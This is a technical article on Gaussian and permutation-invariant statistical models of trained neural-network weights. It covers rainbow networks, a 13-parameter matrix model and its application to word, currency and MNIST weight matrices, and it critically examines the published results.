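Most of the tests used learned scattering networks. In these, fixed wavelet filters detect patterns of set sizes and orientations, and training only adjusts how the network mixes the resulting channels. The Gaussian model thus has to describe the mixing weights but not the filters. With seven hidden layers, Guth and colleagues obtained these accuracies on CIFAR-10 at their largest width:

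| Network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trained | 92% |
| Sampled, with the rotated classifier | 85% |
| Sampled, with a retrained classifier | 89% |
| Most methods with fixed features in several layers | below 83% |
| Best method with fixed features | 90% |

Covariances from a single trained network were enough for this. Retraining the classifier recovered four of the seven lost points, so the sampled features were better than the first result suggests. But the last row shows that a network can reach 89% accuracy on this dataset without learned features. A more direct baseline would be the same scattering network with independent entries and a retrained classifier.

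The sampled networks fall further behind the trained ones as width shrinks. *Rainbow Networks*, a poster on the work, shows this for widths from an eighth to four times that of a base network. For ImageNet, Guth and colleagues give no accuracy for sampled networks and report only that the Gaussian model is inadequate at the widths used in practice.

They suggest that specialised neurons are a likely reason. Suppose some neurons in a layer detect vertical edges and others detect horizontal ones. A Gaussian with mean zero that makes both patterns likely must make every blend of them equally likely, so most neurons drawn from it respond partly to both. For the same reason, a single Gaussian cannot reproduce the orientation-selective filters of ordinary convolutional networks. A mixture of Gaussians, as in the theory of grokking, could represent separate groups of neurons.

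The model may work for the scattering networks because training mostly stretched the whole set of neurons along a few shared directions, and the neurons otherwise hardly moved relative to one another. In the two-weight example, this would stretch a round cloud of neurons threefold along the diagonal. If the initial neurons are independent Gaussian draws, the stretched ones are too. These networks started from uniform weights, but the weight distributions became Gaussian within one pass through the data. This could be because stretching along a direction spread over many inputs adds a sum of many initial weights to each weight.

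Only a few directions in the weights seemed to matter. In smaller scattering networks with three hidden layers, Guth and colleagues could reduce a layer's weights from 128 directions to about 30 without losing accuracy.

### Convolution filters from a learned covariance

A milder test is to draw only some of the weights from a fitted Gaussian and train the rest. Trockman, Willmott and Kolter (2022), in *Understanding the Covariance Structure of Convolutional Filters*, did this with networks that apply a separate filter to each channel. A 9 × 9 filter has 81 weights, so its covariance matrix contains 3,321 different numbers, while the 512 filters of one layer contain 41,472. They computed a mean and covariance for each layer of a trained network, drew new filters and then trained a new network on ImageNet for ten epochs. In some runs they froze the filters, so that only the other weights could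 learn:

| Initial filters | Accuracy, filters trained | Accuracy, filters frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform and independent | 54.5% | 47.4% |
| Gaussian, covariance from the same design | 55.5% | 53.4% |
| Gaussian, covariance from a network with 64 filters per layer | 55.2% | 52.7% |
| Copied from the trained network | 55.1% | 54.4% |

With frozen filters, the Gaussian draws gave six of the seven points gained by copying the trained filters. So in this case the covariance captures most of what is useful about the filters, as long as the rest of the network can adapt to the drawn ones. In the rainbow test, only the classifier can adapt.

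Trockman and colleagues also built covariances by hand, without a trained network. In these covariances, neighbouring weights are positively correlated, weights near the centre vary more, and both patterns get broader in deeper layers. Three parameters set the covariances for a whole network. After 50 epochs, ConvNeXt-Tiny reached 75.2% accuracy with frozen filters drawn using these covariances, 64.2% with frozen filters drawn from a uniform distribution, and 76.0% with uniformly initialized filters that were then trained. The hand-built covariances worked poorly for 3 × 3 filters, and they lowered the accuracy of a smaller ConvNeXt when its filters were trained.

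The covariance may depend more on natural images than on the particular task. *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs* (Guth and Ménard, 2024) compares aligned covariances from networks trained on different natural-image datasets. For a range of layers, the main directions of these covariances appeared to be the same.

### Deeper and larger networks

*Learning Stochastic Rainbow Networks* reports that a 2024 attempt to repeat the rainbow result with ResNet18 failed. The paper then trains the covariances directly instead of fitting them to trained weights, drawing new weights for all intermediate layers and realigning them at every step. This worked in deeper models, which outperformed shallow ones at large widths. Deep networks can therefore do the task with Gaussian weights, but ordinary training does not necessarily produce such weights. In related experiments, *Learning and Aligning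 Structured Random Feature Networks* (White, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2024) found that covariances between channels mattered more than those within filters, and that classification required aligning both weights and activations.

Work from 2026 generates larger networks without fitting a Gaussian to their weights. *DeepWeightFlow* (2026) produces complete weights for vision transformers and for BERT, with up to about 100 million parameters. It transforms Gaussian noise step by step with a function learned from 100 trained networks, so the final weights can have almost any distribution. The method can first put the neurons of the training networks into a common order, which helps when the learned function is small. *Permutation-Equivariant Flow Matching for Alignment-Free Neural Weight Generation* (2026) avoids that step by using a function that treats every ordering alike, and tests the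 approach on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks.

*Neural Thickets* (2026) uses a plain Gaussian on pretrained models, but centres it on the pretrained weights. This is a much weaker test, because the mean already contains everything the model learned and any network would pass with a small enough variance.

### Why did a sampled network fail?

Low accuracy may mean that the weights are not Gaussian, that the covariance is poorly estimated, or both. A layer with 512 neurons and 512 inputs has 131,328 variances and covariances to estimate from only 512 neurons. Suppose the true covariance is the identity, so there is nothing to learn. The trained matrix, suitably scaled, has singular values up to 2, but a new draw from its estimated covariance has singular values up to 2.6, because random variation enters both the estimate and the draw. The estimate also distorts learned directions. If the weights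 have a variance of 5 along one direction and 1 along all others, the estimated variance is about 6.25, along a direction whose squared cosine with the true one is only 0.75. Guth and colleagues acknowledge that their simple estimator isn't the best available.

The neurons may also depend on one another, whereas the method draws them separately. Suppose training produced ReLU neurons in opposite pairs, with weights $w$ and $-w$. Since

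$$\mathrm{act}(w\cdot x) - \mathrm{act}(-w\cdot x) = w\cdot x,$$

each pair can pass on a weighted sum exactly. Every single neuron could follow the right Gaussian, with the right covariance, but independent draws would break up the pairs.

Narrow sampled networks should do worse even if the Gaussian model is correct, because an average over few independent neurons is noisy. The drop in accuracy at small widths is therefore weaker evidence of non-Gaussian weights than Guth and colleagues suggest.

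One could separate these causes by drawing whole neurons at random from a pool of aligned trained networks. This would keep the real distribution of the weights and require no covariance estimate, but would still break any dependence between neurons. If such a network worked where the Gaussian one failed, the failure would be due to either the Gaussian shape or the covariance estimate. Repeating the Gaussian draw with a covariance averaged over many networks would help to show which. Guth and colleagues have already trained 50 scattering networks to study their covariances, so most of the computing for CIFAR-10 is done.

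## A Gaussian model that respects the relabelling of neurons

The rainbow model treats the neurons of a layer as independent draws. Hirst and Ramgoolam instead allow every dependence between matrix entries that stays the same when the neurons are relabelled. The most general Gaussian model of this kind has 13 parameters, whether the matrix is 10 × 10 or 2,000 × 2,000.

### From billions of parameters to thirteen

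A Gaussian distribution over $N \times N$ matrices has $N^2$ means and $N^2(N^2+1)/2$ variances and covariances, or roughly $N^4/2$ parameters. For a 512 × 512 matrix that is 34 billion.

Now give the neurons new labels, so that neuron $i$ becomes neuron $\sigma(i)$, and relabel rows and columns in the same way:

$$W_{ij} \to W_{\sigma(i)\sigma(j)}.$$

The 13-parameter model contains only the Gaussians that stay the same under every such relabelling. Some relabelling turns $W_{11}$ into $W_{22}$, and the same is true of any two diagonal entries, so all diagonal entries must have the same mean. All off-diagonal entries must share a mean for the same reason. No relabelling turns $W_{11}$ into $W_{12}$, because equal labels stay equal, so the model has two separate mean parameters.

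The covariance of two entries can depend only on which of their four labels coincide. For example, $W_{12}$ and $W_{13}$ share a row, so their covariance must equal that of $W_{58}$ and $W_{54}$. For $N \ge 4$ this leaves eleven distinct covariances, including the two kinds of variance. Together with the two means, one for diagonal entries and one for off-diagonal entries, they give the model 13 parameters.

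Each case corresponds to a polynomial that relabelling leaves unchanged, and each polynomial corresponds to a small directed graph. The graph has a node for every label in the sum and an arrow from $i$ to $j$ for every factor $W_{ij}$. (In a network, the signal travels the other way, from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$.) The sums run over all values of the labels, including equal ones.

| Invariant | Sum of | Graph | Example of the pair |
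|---|---|---|---|
| $I_1$ | $W_{ii}$ | a loop | |
| $I_2$ | $W_{ij}$ | an arrow | |
| $I_3$ | $W_{ij}^2$ | two arrows side by side | $W_{12}$ with itself |
| $I_4$ | $W_{ij}W_{ji}$ | two nodes, an arrow each way | $W_{12}, W_{21}$ |
| $I_5$ | $W_{ii}W_{ij}$ | a loop with an arrow leaving its node | $W_{11}, W_{12}$ |
| $I_6$ | $W_{ii}W_{ji}$ | a loop with an arrow reaching its node | $W_{11}, W_{21}$ |
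| $I_7$ | $W_{ij}W_{ik}$ | two arrows leaving one node | $W_{12}, W_{13}$ |
| $I_8$ | $W_{ij}W_{kj}$ | two arrows reaching one node | $W_{13}, W_{23}$ |
| $I_9$ | $W_{ij}W_{jk}$ | a chain of two arrows | $W_{12}, W_{23}$ |
| $I_{10}$ | $W_{ij}W_{kl}$ | two separate arrows | $W_{12}, W_{34}$ |
| $I_{11}$ | $W_{ii}^2$ | two loops on one node | $W_{11}$ with itself |
| $I_{12}$ | $W_{ii}W_{jj}$ | loops on two nodes | $W_{11}, W_{22}$ |
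| $I_{13}$ | $W_{ii}W_{jk}$ | a loop and a separate arrow | $W_{11}, W_{23}$ |

Of these sums, $I_7$ adds up the squared row totals, $I_8$ adds up the squared column totals, and $I_{10}$ is the square of the sum of all the entries. $I_9$ multiplies each neuron's column total by its row total and adds up the results. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (0, 4) has column totals 1 and 6 and row totals 3 and 4, so $I_9 = 1\times3 + 6\times4 = 27$. Swapping the two neurons' labels gives the rows (4, 0) and (2, 1), and $I_9$ is still 27.

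Graphs with three or four arrows give the cubic and quartic invariants, which the model has to predict.

### Splitting the matrix into blocks

The eleven covariances are hard to work with because changing one can make the distribution invalid, for example by making a variance negative. Ramgoolam (2018), in *Permutation Invariant Gaussian Matrix Models*, solved the general model by rotating the $N^2$ entries into new variables that are mostly uncorrelated.

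Let $R_i$ be the row totals, $C_j$ the column totals and $T$ the overall total. The new variables start with two single numbers,

$$t_1 = \frac{T}{N}, \qquad t_2 = \frac{I_1 - T/N}{\sqrt{N-1}}.$$

The number $t_2$ measures how far the diagonal sum exceeds its fair share of the total. Next come two lists with one number per neuron, which describe how column and row totals differ from their averages:

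$$c_j = \frac{C_j - T/N}{\sqrt N}, \qquad r_i = \frac{R_i - T/N}{\sqrt N}.$$

Subtracting the row, column and overall averages leaves a matrix whose rows and columns all sum to zero. Subtracting the mean from its diagonal and multiplying by $\sqrt{N/(N-2)}$ gives a third list, $d_i$. Each of the three lists sums to zero, so it has $N-1$ free numbers.

The remaining parts are a symmetric matrix $A$ with zeros on the diagonal and an antisymmetric matrix $B$ ($B_{ij} = -B_{ji}$). Every row and column of both matrices sums to zero. These blocks are irreducible representations of the group of relabellings, meaning that they cannot be split into smaller blocks that every relabelling preserves.

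| Block | Copies | Free numbers per copy | Total for $N = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single numbers $t_1, t_2$ | 2 | $1$ | 2 |
| Lists $c, r, d$ | 3 | $N-1$ | 27 |
| Symmetric remainder $A$ | 1 | $N(N-3)/2$ | 35 |
| Antisymmetric remainder $B$ | 1 | $(N-1)(N-2)/2$ | 36 |

The totals add up to 100, the number of entries, so nothing has gone missing.

Relabelling rules out most dependences between the blocks. If neurons 1 and 2 swap labels, the difference $c_1 - c_2$ changes sign but $t_1$ does not change, so the difference must have zero mean and zero covariance with $t_1$. By the same kind of argument, known as Schur's lemma, different kinds of block have zero covariance with one another, and all the free numbers in one copy have the same variance.

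That leaves two means for $t_1$ and $t_2$, and three numbers for their variances and covariance. The three lists have three variances and three covariances, while $A$ and $B$ have one variance each:

$$2 + 3 + 6 + 1 + 1 = 13.$$

With $t = (t_1, t_2)$ and $h_i = (c_i, r_i, d_i)$, the probability density is

$$p(W) \propto \exp\Big[\mu^{\mathsf T}t - \tfrac12 t^{\mathsf T}\Lambda_0 t - \tfrac12\sum_i h_i^{\mathsf T}\Lambda_H h_i - \tfrac12\Lambda_2\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}^2 - \tfrac12\Lambda_3\sum_{i,j}B_{ij}^2\Big].$$

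Here $\mu$ contains two numbers, $\Lambda_0$ is a symmetric 2 × 2 matrix, $\Lambda_H$ is a symmetric 3 × 3 matrix, and $\Lambda_2$ and $\Lambda_3$ are single numbers. The density is well defined if $\Lambda_2$ and $\Lambda_3$ are positive and $\Lambda_0$ and $\Lambda_H$ have only positive eigenvalues. These conditions are much easier to check than the corresponding conditions for a covariance matrix with $N^2$ rows.

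### Reading the parameters

Hirst and Ramgoolam use the means and the inverses of the $\Lambda$'s as parameters, which they call $f_1$ to $f_{13}$. In these terms every parameter is a mean, a variance or a covariance:

| Parameter | What it measures |
|---|---|
| $f_1$, $f_2$ | Means of $t_1$ (overall total) and $t_2$ (excess on the diagonal) |
| $f_3$, $f_5$; $f_4$ | Variances of $t_1$ and $t_2$ between matrices; their covariance |
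| $f_6$, $f_9$, $f_{11}$ | How much column totals, row totals and diagonal entries vary from neuron to neuron |
| $f_7$, $f_8$, $f_{10}$ | Covariances of column with row, column with diagonal, and row with diagonal |
| $f_{12}$, $f_{13}$ | Variances of the symmetric and antisymmetric remainders |

The simple Gaussian belongs to this family. Rotating independent Gaussian numbers of equal variance gives independent Gaussian numbers with the same variance, so the seven variances $f_3$, $f_5$, $f_6$, $f_9$, $f_{11}$, $f_{12}$ and $f_{13}$ all equal $\sigma^2$, and the four covariances are zero. The parameter $f_1$ is $N$ times the mean of the entries, and $f_2$ is zero. For a 10 × 10 matrix with a standard Gaussian initialization, all seven variances are 0.1.

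A uniform initialization has seven variances of 0.033 and otherwise the same parameters, even though its entries are not Gaussian. The parameters depend only on means and covariances, so fitting them cannot show whether the distribution is Gaussian. Testing that requires the cubic and quartic invariants.

Some other members of the family also have more symmetry than relabelling requires. *Permutation invariance, partition algebras and large N matrix models* (2023) states that at certain parameter values the distribution stays the same even under rotations.

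### Two parameters by hand

To fit the model, one averages the 13 invariants over an ensemble and solves for the parameters. Earlier work solved for them numerically, and Hirst and Ramgoolam give explicit formulas, two of which are simple enough to derive here.

For 10 × 10 matrices with independent Gaussian entries of mean 0 and variance 0.1, $I_3$ averages 100 × 0.1 = 10. In $I_4$ only the ten diagonal terms have a nonzero average, so it averages 1. Similarly, $I_7$, $I_8$ and $I_{10}$ average 10, and $I_9$ averages 1.

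For $f_6$, the squares of the column list add up to

$$\sum_j c_j^2 = \frac1N\left(I_8 - \frac{I_{10}}{N}\right),$$

which averages $(10 - 1)/10 = 0.9$. The list has nine free numbers, so each has variance $f_6 = 0.1$.

For $f_{13}$, start with the antisymmetric half of the matrix, $(W - W^{\mathsf T})/2$. The sum of its squared entries is $(I_3 - I_4)/2$, or 4.5 on average. Part of this comes from neurons whose row and column totals differ, and belongs to the lists $c$ and $r$. That part is $(I_7 + I_8 - 2I_9)/(2N)$, here 0.9. The remaining 3.6 belongs to $B$, which has 36 free numbers, so $f_{13} = 0.1$ as well. In general,

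$$f_{13} = \frac{N(I_3 - I_4) - I_7 - I_8 + 2I_9}{N(N-1)(N-2)}.$$

Suppose training makes some neurons' outgoing weights mostly positive and others' mostly negative, so that $I_8$ rises from 10 to 19 while the other averages stay the same. Then $f_6$ doubles to 0.2 and $f_{13}$ falls to 0.0875. The squared entries still add up to 10, but more of that sum comes from the column totals and less from the remainder.

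### Which relabelling does a network allow?

So far the rows and columns have changed labels together. In a feed-forward network they don't have to. The rows and columns of a matrix between two hidden layers belong to different layers, and each layer can have its own permutation. The full symmetry is therefore

$$W_{ij} \to W_{\sigma(i)\tau(j)},$$

with unrelated permutations $\sigma$ and $\tau$.

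Hirst and Ramgoolam acknowledge this larger symmetry but use only the case $\sigma = \tau$, for which a solved model already existed. They suggest using separate permutations to extend their work to non-square matrices. But separate permutations matter just as much for square matrices, and they leave far fewer than 13 parameters. This conclusion is not in their paper, so the full argument follows.

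The symmetry applies to the trained weights as well as to the function the network computes. Suppose the initial entries of each matrix are independent draws from one distribution, the update rule treats all neurons alike (as SGD and Adam do), and the order of the examples does not depend on how the neurons are labelled. Then relabelling the neurons at the start of training gives an equally likely starting point, and training from there leads to the same end point with the neurons relabelled in the same way. The distribution of the weights over runs therefore has the symmetry at every step of training.

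Separate relabelling can turn any entry into any other, including $W_{11}$ into $W_{12}$, so there is only one mean. The covariance of $W_{ij}$ and $W_{kl}$ can depend only on whether $i = k$ and whether $j = l$. That gives four cases: the same entry, two entries in one row, two in one column, and two with neither in common. The invariants that survive are

$$T, \qquad \sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2, \qquad \sum_i R_i^2, \qquad \sum_j C_j^2, \qquad T^2,$$

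one linear and four quadratic. The most general Gaussian with the full symmetry has five parameters.

In the earlier 2 × 2 example, swapping the rows (1, 2) and (0, 4) without swapping the columns changes the diagonal sum from 5 to 2 and $I_9$ from 27 to 22, so neither is invariant under row swaps alone. The five sums above stay at 7, 21, 25, 37 and 49.

Counting blocks gives the same number of parameters. *Improving fine-grained expressivity of graph neural networks* (2026) shows that when rows and columns are relabelled separately, an $n \times m$ matrix splits into four blocks with 1, $m-1$, $n-1$ and $(n-1)(m-1)$ free numbers. Each block transforms differently under relabelling, so the model has no covariances between blocks and needs only one variance for each. Adding one mean gives five parameters, whether or not the matrix is square. *Exploiting weight-space symmetries for approximating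 curvature* (2026) also considers separate permutation groups for row and column indices.

The five-parameter model sits inside the 13-parameter one. The parameters $f_1$, $f_3$, $f_6$ and $f_9$ remain free, and the others must satisfy

$$f_2 = f_4 = f_7 = f_8 = f_{10} = 0, \qquad f_5 = f_{11} = f_{12} = f_{13}.$$

The common value of the last four is the variance of everything that row, column and overall totals leave unexplained:

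$$\frac{I_3 - (I_7 + I_8)/N + I_{10}/N^2}{(N-1)^2}.$$

For the 10 × 10 start this is $(10 - 2 + 0.1)/81 = 0.1$, as it should be.

In many cases one can also write the model as

$$W_{ij} = m + g + a_i + b_j + e_{ij},$$

where $m$ is a constant, $g$ is a shift shared by the whole matrix, $a_i$ and $b_j$ are shifts for each row and each column, and $e_{ij}$ is independent noise. Statisticians know this as a two-way random-effects model. (It cannot describe matrices whose row or column totals vary less than independent entries would make them vary, which the five-parameter model allows.)

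So for a matrix between two hidden layers, the 13-parameter model is correct, but eight of its parameters are redundant. If their fitted values violated the equations above by more than sampling error, one should suspect a bug or an asymmetry in the training setup before concluding that the network had learned something.

### The last layer is different

Only the columns of the last matrix can be relabelled freely, because its rows belong to the output neurons, which have fixed meanings. In a network that recognises digits, one row holds the weights for "1" and another the weights for "8". These digits differ in shape and in which other digits they resemble, so the two rows can have different statistics in every run.

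A Gaussian that respects this smaller symmetry has many more parameters. With ten classes, it has 10 means, one for each row. It also has two covariances for each of the 55 pairs of rows (counting a row paired with itself), one for entries in the same column and one for entries in different columns. The total is $10 + 2\times55 = 120$ parameters.

The 13-parameter model does not account for these differences between rows. The model's invariants pool rows with different variances, and such a mixture has heavier tails than a Gaussian, so a Gaussian last layer can look non-Gaussian. A poor fit in the last layer is therefore harder to interpret than a poor fit between hidden layers.

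The joint relabelling is right for some other designs. In a recurrent network, which feeds a layer's output back into the same layer, rows and columns refer to the same neurons. The same is true in a network that computes $x + \mathrm{act}(Wx)$, because the addition ties neuron $i$ of the output to neuron $i$ of the input. In both cases the diagonal entries are special, and all 13 parameters could matter.

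Even the correct model of a single matrix leaves out dependences between layers, because the rows of one matrix and the columns of the next correspond to the same neurons. *Permutation invariant Gaussian 2-matrix models* (2021) extends the 13-parameter construction to pairs of matrices, but it applies the same permutation to the rows and columns of both. A model of neighbouring layers in a feed-forward network would need a separate permutation for each layer of neurons.

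### Where the model came from

The 13-parameter model was designed for matrices that represent words. In *Linguistic Matrix Theory*, Kartsaklis, Ramgoolam and Sadrzadeh (2017) described each noun by how often it occurs near each of up to 2,000 common words, using 2.8 billion tokens of web text and Wikipedia. They represented each adjective and verb by a matrix. The matrix for "red", for example, should turn the list of numbers for "car" into the list for "red car". They fitted matrices for 273 adjectives and 171 verbs, in sizes from 300 × 300 to 2,000 × 2,000.

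Rows and columns here refer to the same common words, whose order is arbitrary, so they are relabelled together. The diagonal entries also differ from the others. In *Gaussianity and typicality in matrix distributional semantics*, Ramgoolam, Sadrzadeh and Sword (2019) later fitted parameters that give a mean diagonal entry of about 0.023 for the largest adjective matrices, a hundred times the mean off-diagonal entry. The column variance $f_6$ is 0.0145, against 0.0003 for the row variance $f_9$ and 0.0002 for the two remainders. A simple Gaussian would need these variances to be equal.

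Kartsaklis and colleagues began with a simpler model. Its five parameters, a different set from the five derived above, were the means and variances of the diagonal and off-diagonal entries and the covariance between $W_{ij}$ and $W_{ji}$. A Gaussian's means and covariances determine its higher-order averages, so they could compare the model's predictions with measured values. The ratio of predicted to measured was 0.57 for the cubes of the diagonal entries, 0.33 for their fourth powers, and as low as 0.006 for other invariants.

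Ramgoolam and colleagues repeated the test on the same matrices with all 13 parameters and ten cubic and quartic invariants. These are some of the ratios for the 2,000 × 2,000 matrices:

| Sum of | Nodes | Adjectives | Verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $W_{ii}^3$ | 1 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| $W_{ij}^3$ | 2 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| $W_{ij}W_{jk}W_{ki}$ | 3 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| $W_{ij}W_{jj}W_{jk}$ | 3 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| $W_{ij}W_{jk}W_{ll}$ | 4 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
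| $W_{ij}W_{kl}W_{mn}$ | 6 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| $W_{ij}W_{kl}W_{mn}W_{pq}$ | 8 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

The extra parameters could not improve the ratio for $W_{ii}^3$, because the predicted value depends only on the mean and variance of the diagonal entries, which the simpler model already matched. For invariants with four or more nodes, all the ratios are at least 0.90, and Ramgoolam and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the matrices are Gaussian.

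The ratios are a poor guide, however. The sum with six nodes is just $T^3$, the cube of the matrix's total. For verbs, the fitted parameters give $T$ a mean of 858 and a standard deviation of 470, so a Gaussian predicts an average cube of

$$858^3 + 3\times858\times470^2 \approx 1.20 \text{ billion}.$$

The measured average was 1.26 billion, which gives the ratio of 0.95. But nearly all of that average comes from the mean and the variance, which the fit had already matched. Only the gap of 0.06 billion is new information. Dividing it by $470^3$ gives a skewness of about 0.6 for the total, whereas chance alone would typically produce 0.2 in a sample of 171 verbs.

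For the sum of $W_{ij}^3$, the ratio is only 0.22, but the gap corresponds to an average skewness of about 0.15 in the single entries, which is small. The entries have a mean close to zero, so the predicted average is tiny and even slight skewness outweighs it. Measured by the single entries, the other invariant departs further from a Gaussian, even though its ratio is better.

The symmetry may also suit words less well than hidden neurons, because each common word labels the same row in every adjective's matrix. The order of the words is arbitrary, but their statistics can still differ. If some words have consistently larger entries than others, pooling them will produce departures from a Gaussian, as it can for digit classes in the last layer of a network.

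*Permutation invariant matrix statistics and computational language tasks* (2022) applies the same kind of test to another collection of verb matrices, again using 13 averages to fix the parameters. According to Hirst and Ramgoolam, the small departures from the model in this line of work helped an algorithm tell synonyms from antonyms.

### Currency markets

Barnes, Ramgoolam and Stephanou (2023), in *Permutation invariant Gaussian matrix models for financial correlation matrices*, applied the method to finance. They computed a 19 × 19 correlation matrix for each of 446 days from high-frequency exchange-rate data. A correlation matrix is symmetric, and subtracting the ones on its diagonal leaves zeros there. These conditions leave only one number, one list and the symmetric remainder $A$, so the model has four parameters, consisting of one mean and three variances.

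Instead of a ratio, Barnes and colleagues used a deviation,

$$\Delta = \frac{|\text{predicted average} - \text{measured average}|}{\text{standard deviation of the invariant between days}}.$$

This avoids the trouble with means near zero. The paper calls the overall fit good because the deviations for the cubic and quartic invariants are small. But a small deviation can still be statistically significant. Averaging over 446 days reduces the chance error by a factor of 21, so a deviation of 0.1 is already about two standard errors. The model also allows matrices that could not be correlation matrices, since a Gaussian puts no limit on the size of an entry.

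They then used the 31 cubic and quartic invariants to describe each day by a short list of numbers and looked for unusual days. These days coincided with major events in economic calendars significantly more often than expected by chance. The best results came from the invariants that the Gaussian model had predicted least accurately.

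## Fitting the 13-parameter model to networks trained on handwritten digits

In October 2025 Hirst and Ramgoolam fitted the 13-parameter model, previously used for words and currencies, to the weights of small neural networks that classify handwritten digits. They fitted it before training and after every pass through the data. The weights grew considerably during training and their average moved away from zero, but the fitted parameters kept a very simple pattern.

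### Two thousand small networks

The networks learned to classify MNIST digits from images of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. Each had three hidden layers of ten neurons and ten outputs, one per digit. Of the four weight matrices in each network, Hirst and Ramgoolam left out the first because it isn't square and kept the other three, which are 10 × 10. Layers 1 and 2 connect one hidden layer to the next, and layer 3 connects the last hidden layer to the outputs. These three matrices hold 300 of the network's 8,140 weights.

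Hirst and Ramgoolam trained the network 1,000 times from the standard Gaussian initialisation and 1,000 times from PyTorch's uniform initialisation. Each run used Adam with a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of 100 images for 50 epochs, or about 30,000 steps. With two initialisations, three layers and 51 points in time (before training and after each epoch), they had 306 ensembles of 1,000 matrices.

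The average accuracy was 89.1% for the Gaussian starts and 90.1% for the uniform ones. The standard error for the Gaussian starts was 0.23 percentage points, so individual runs had a standard deviation of about 7 points. If their accuracies were normally distributed with that mean and spread, about 7% of runs would score above 100%. Much of the spread must therefore come from a minority of runs that did far worse than average, and the ensembles include those runs.

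### Change in standard errors

To measure how far an ensemble has moved from its random start, Hirst and Ramgoolam use a deviation for each of the 13 linear and quadratic invariants,

$$\frac{|\text{average over the 1,000 runs} - \text{expected average at the start}|}{\text{standard error of that average at the start}}.$$

The deviations here are divided by a standard error, whereas the currency study divided by the standard deviation between days. A standard error shrinks as the number of runs grows, so 4,000 runs would double all the large deviations without any change in the weights.

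Take $I_3$, the sum of the squared entries. With a Gaussian start each entry has variance 0.1, so $I_3$ averages 10. The square of one entry has variance $3\times0.1^2 - 0.1^2 = 0.02$, the sum of a hundred of them has variance 2, and the average over 1,000 runs has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{2/1000} = 0.045.$$

After training, $I_3$ in layer 3 averages about 26.6, which means the average squared entry grew by a factor of 2.7. The deviation is 16.6/0.0447, or about 372.

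$I_3$ had the largest deviation in every layer, at every epoch and for both initialisations. That is partly because $I_3$ is the easiest invariant to measure precisely. Others changed more in proportion, as these averages for layer 3 with a Gaussian start show:

| Invariant | Before | After | Growth | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $I_3$, squared entries | 10 | 27 | 2.7 times | 372 |
| $I_7$, squared row totals | 10 | 20 | 2.0 times | about 95 |
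| $I_8$, squared column totals | 10 | 35 | 3.5 times | about 240 |
| $I_{10}$, square of the overall total | 10 | 71 | 7.1 times | about 190 |

Hirst and Ramgoolam also define a deviation for each fitted parameter in the same way. Averaged over the 13 invariants or the 13 parameters, the deviations after training rise from layer to layer:

| Average deviation | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
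| Invariants, Gaussian start | 25 | 57 | 110 |
| Invariants, uniform start | 127 | 229 | 347 |
| Parameters, Gaussian start | 15 | 32 | 62 |
| Parameters, uniform start | 68 | 130 | 186 |

All of these were around 1 before training. They then grew smoothly, leveling off sooner in the earlier layers. Hirst and Ramgoolam point out that the values roughly double with each layer under Gaussian initialization and grow roughly linearly under uniform initialization. Three layers are too few to distinguish doubling from linear growth, and the third is the output layer, which may behave differently for reasons unrelated to depth.

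They suggest that the uniform start has larger deviations because it begins further from good solutions. But much of the difference comes from the standard errors. Uniform entries have a smaller variance and no tails, so the standard error of $I_3$ is 0.0094, compared with 0.045 for the Gaussian start. In layer 3, $I_3$ rose by 15.6 from the uniform start and 16.6 from the Gaussian one, yet the deviations are 1,651 and 372 standard errors.

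After training, the deviations across the 13 invariants follow a very similar pattern in all three layers, with correlations between layers of 0.88 to 0.97 for networks initialized with Gaussian weights and about 0.99 for those initialized with uniform weights. Training could produce this similarity simply by making the weights larger. Multiplying every entry by the same constant multiplies all the quadratic invariants by the same factor, so two layers that differed only in that constant would have perfectly correlated deviations.

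Some of the published standard errors are too small, although the one for $I_3$ is right. For example, the sum of the ten diagonal entries has variance 1 at initialization, so its square, $I_{12}$, has variance 2, and the standard error over 1,000 runs is 0.045. Hirst and Ramgoolam give 0.033 because they treat $W_{11}W_{22}$ and $W_{22}W_{11}$ as independent terms when they are the same number. The error for $I_{10}$ is the furthest off and should be 1.4 times as large. The correction hardly matters for deviations in the hundreds, but it does matter for the untrained networks. Their largest deviation was 3.75 standard errors, for $I_{12}$ in layer 3, which chance would produce about once in 5,000 tries. With the corrected error it is 2.8, which is unremarkable as the largest of 39 values.

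### The fitted parameters

The parameters follow from the 13 averages by explicit formulas. The variance of the overall total, for instance, is

$$f_3 = \frac{I_{10} - I_2^2}{N^2} = \frac{71 - (-6.3)^2}{100} = 0.31$$

in layer 3, where $I_2$, the sum of all entries, averages −6.3. For the row totals,

$$f_9 = \frac{N I_7 - I_{10}}{N^2(N-1)} = \frac{200 - 71}{900} = 0.14.$$

The 13 averages fix the model's 13 parameters, as Ramgoolam explains in *String theory mathematics and matrix data analysis* (2026). The fitted model therefore reproduces those averages exactly, so the match is not evidence that the weights are Gaussian.

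What the fit can test is symmetry. If rows and columns have separate relabellings, as *Dynamic Neural Graph Encoding of Inference Processes in Deep Weight Space* (2026) also sets out, the five-parameter model should be enough: $f_2$, $f_4$, $f_7$, $f_8$ and $f_{10}$ should be zero, and $f_5$, $f_{11}$, $f_{12}$ and $f_{13}$ equal. These are the values after 50 epochs:

| Start and layer | $f_1$ | $f_3$ | $f_6$ (columns) | $f_9$ (rows) | $f_5, f_{11}, f_{12}, f_{13}$ |
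|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, 1 | 0.38 | 0.082 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.14, 0.14, 0.14, 0.14 |
| Gaussian, 2 | 0.51 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.20, 0.19, 0.20, 0.20 |
| Gaussian, 3 | −0.63 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.28, 0.26, 0.28, 0.27 |
| Uniform, 1 | 0.40 | 0.043 | 0.077 | 0.063 | 0.093, 0.092, 0.091, 0.091 |
| Uniform, 2 | 0.46 | 0.075 | 0.097 | 0.10 | 0.14, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 |
| Uniform, 3 | −0.63 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.089 | 0.19, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 |

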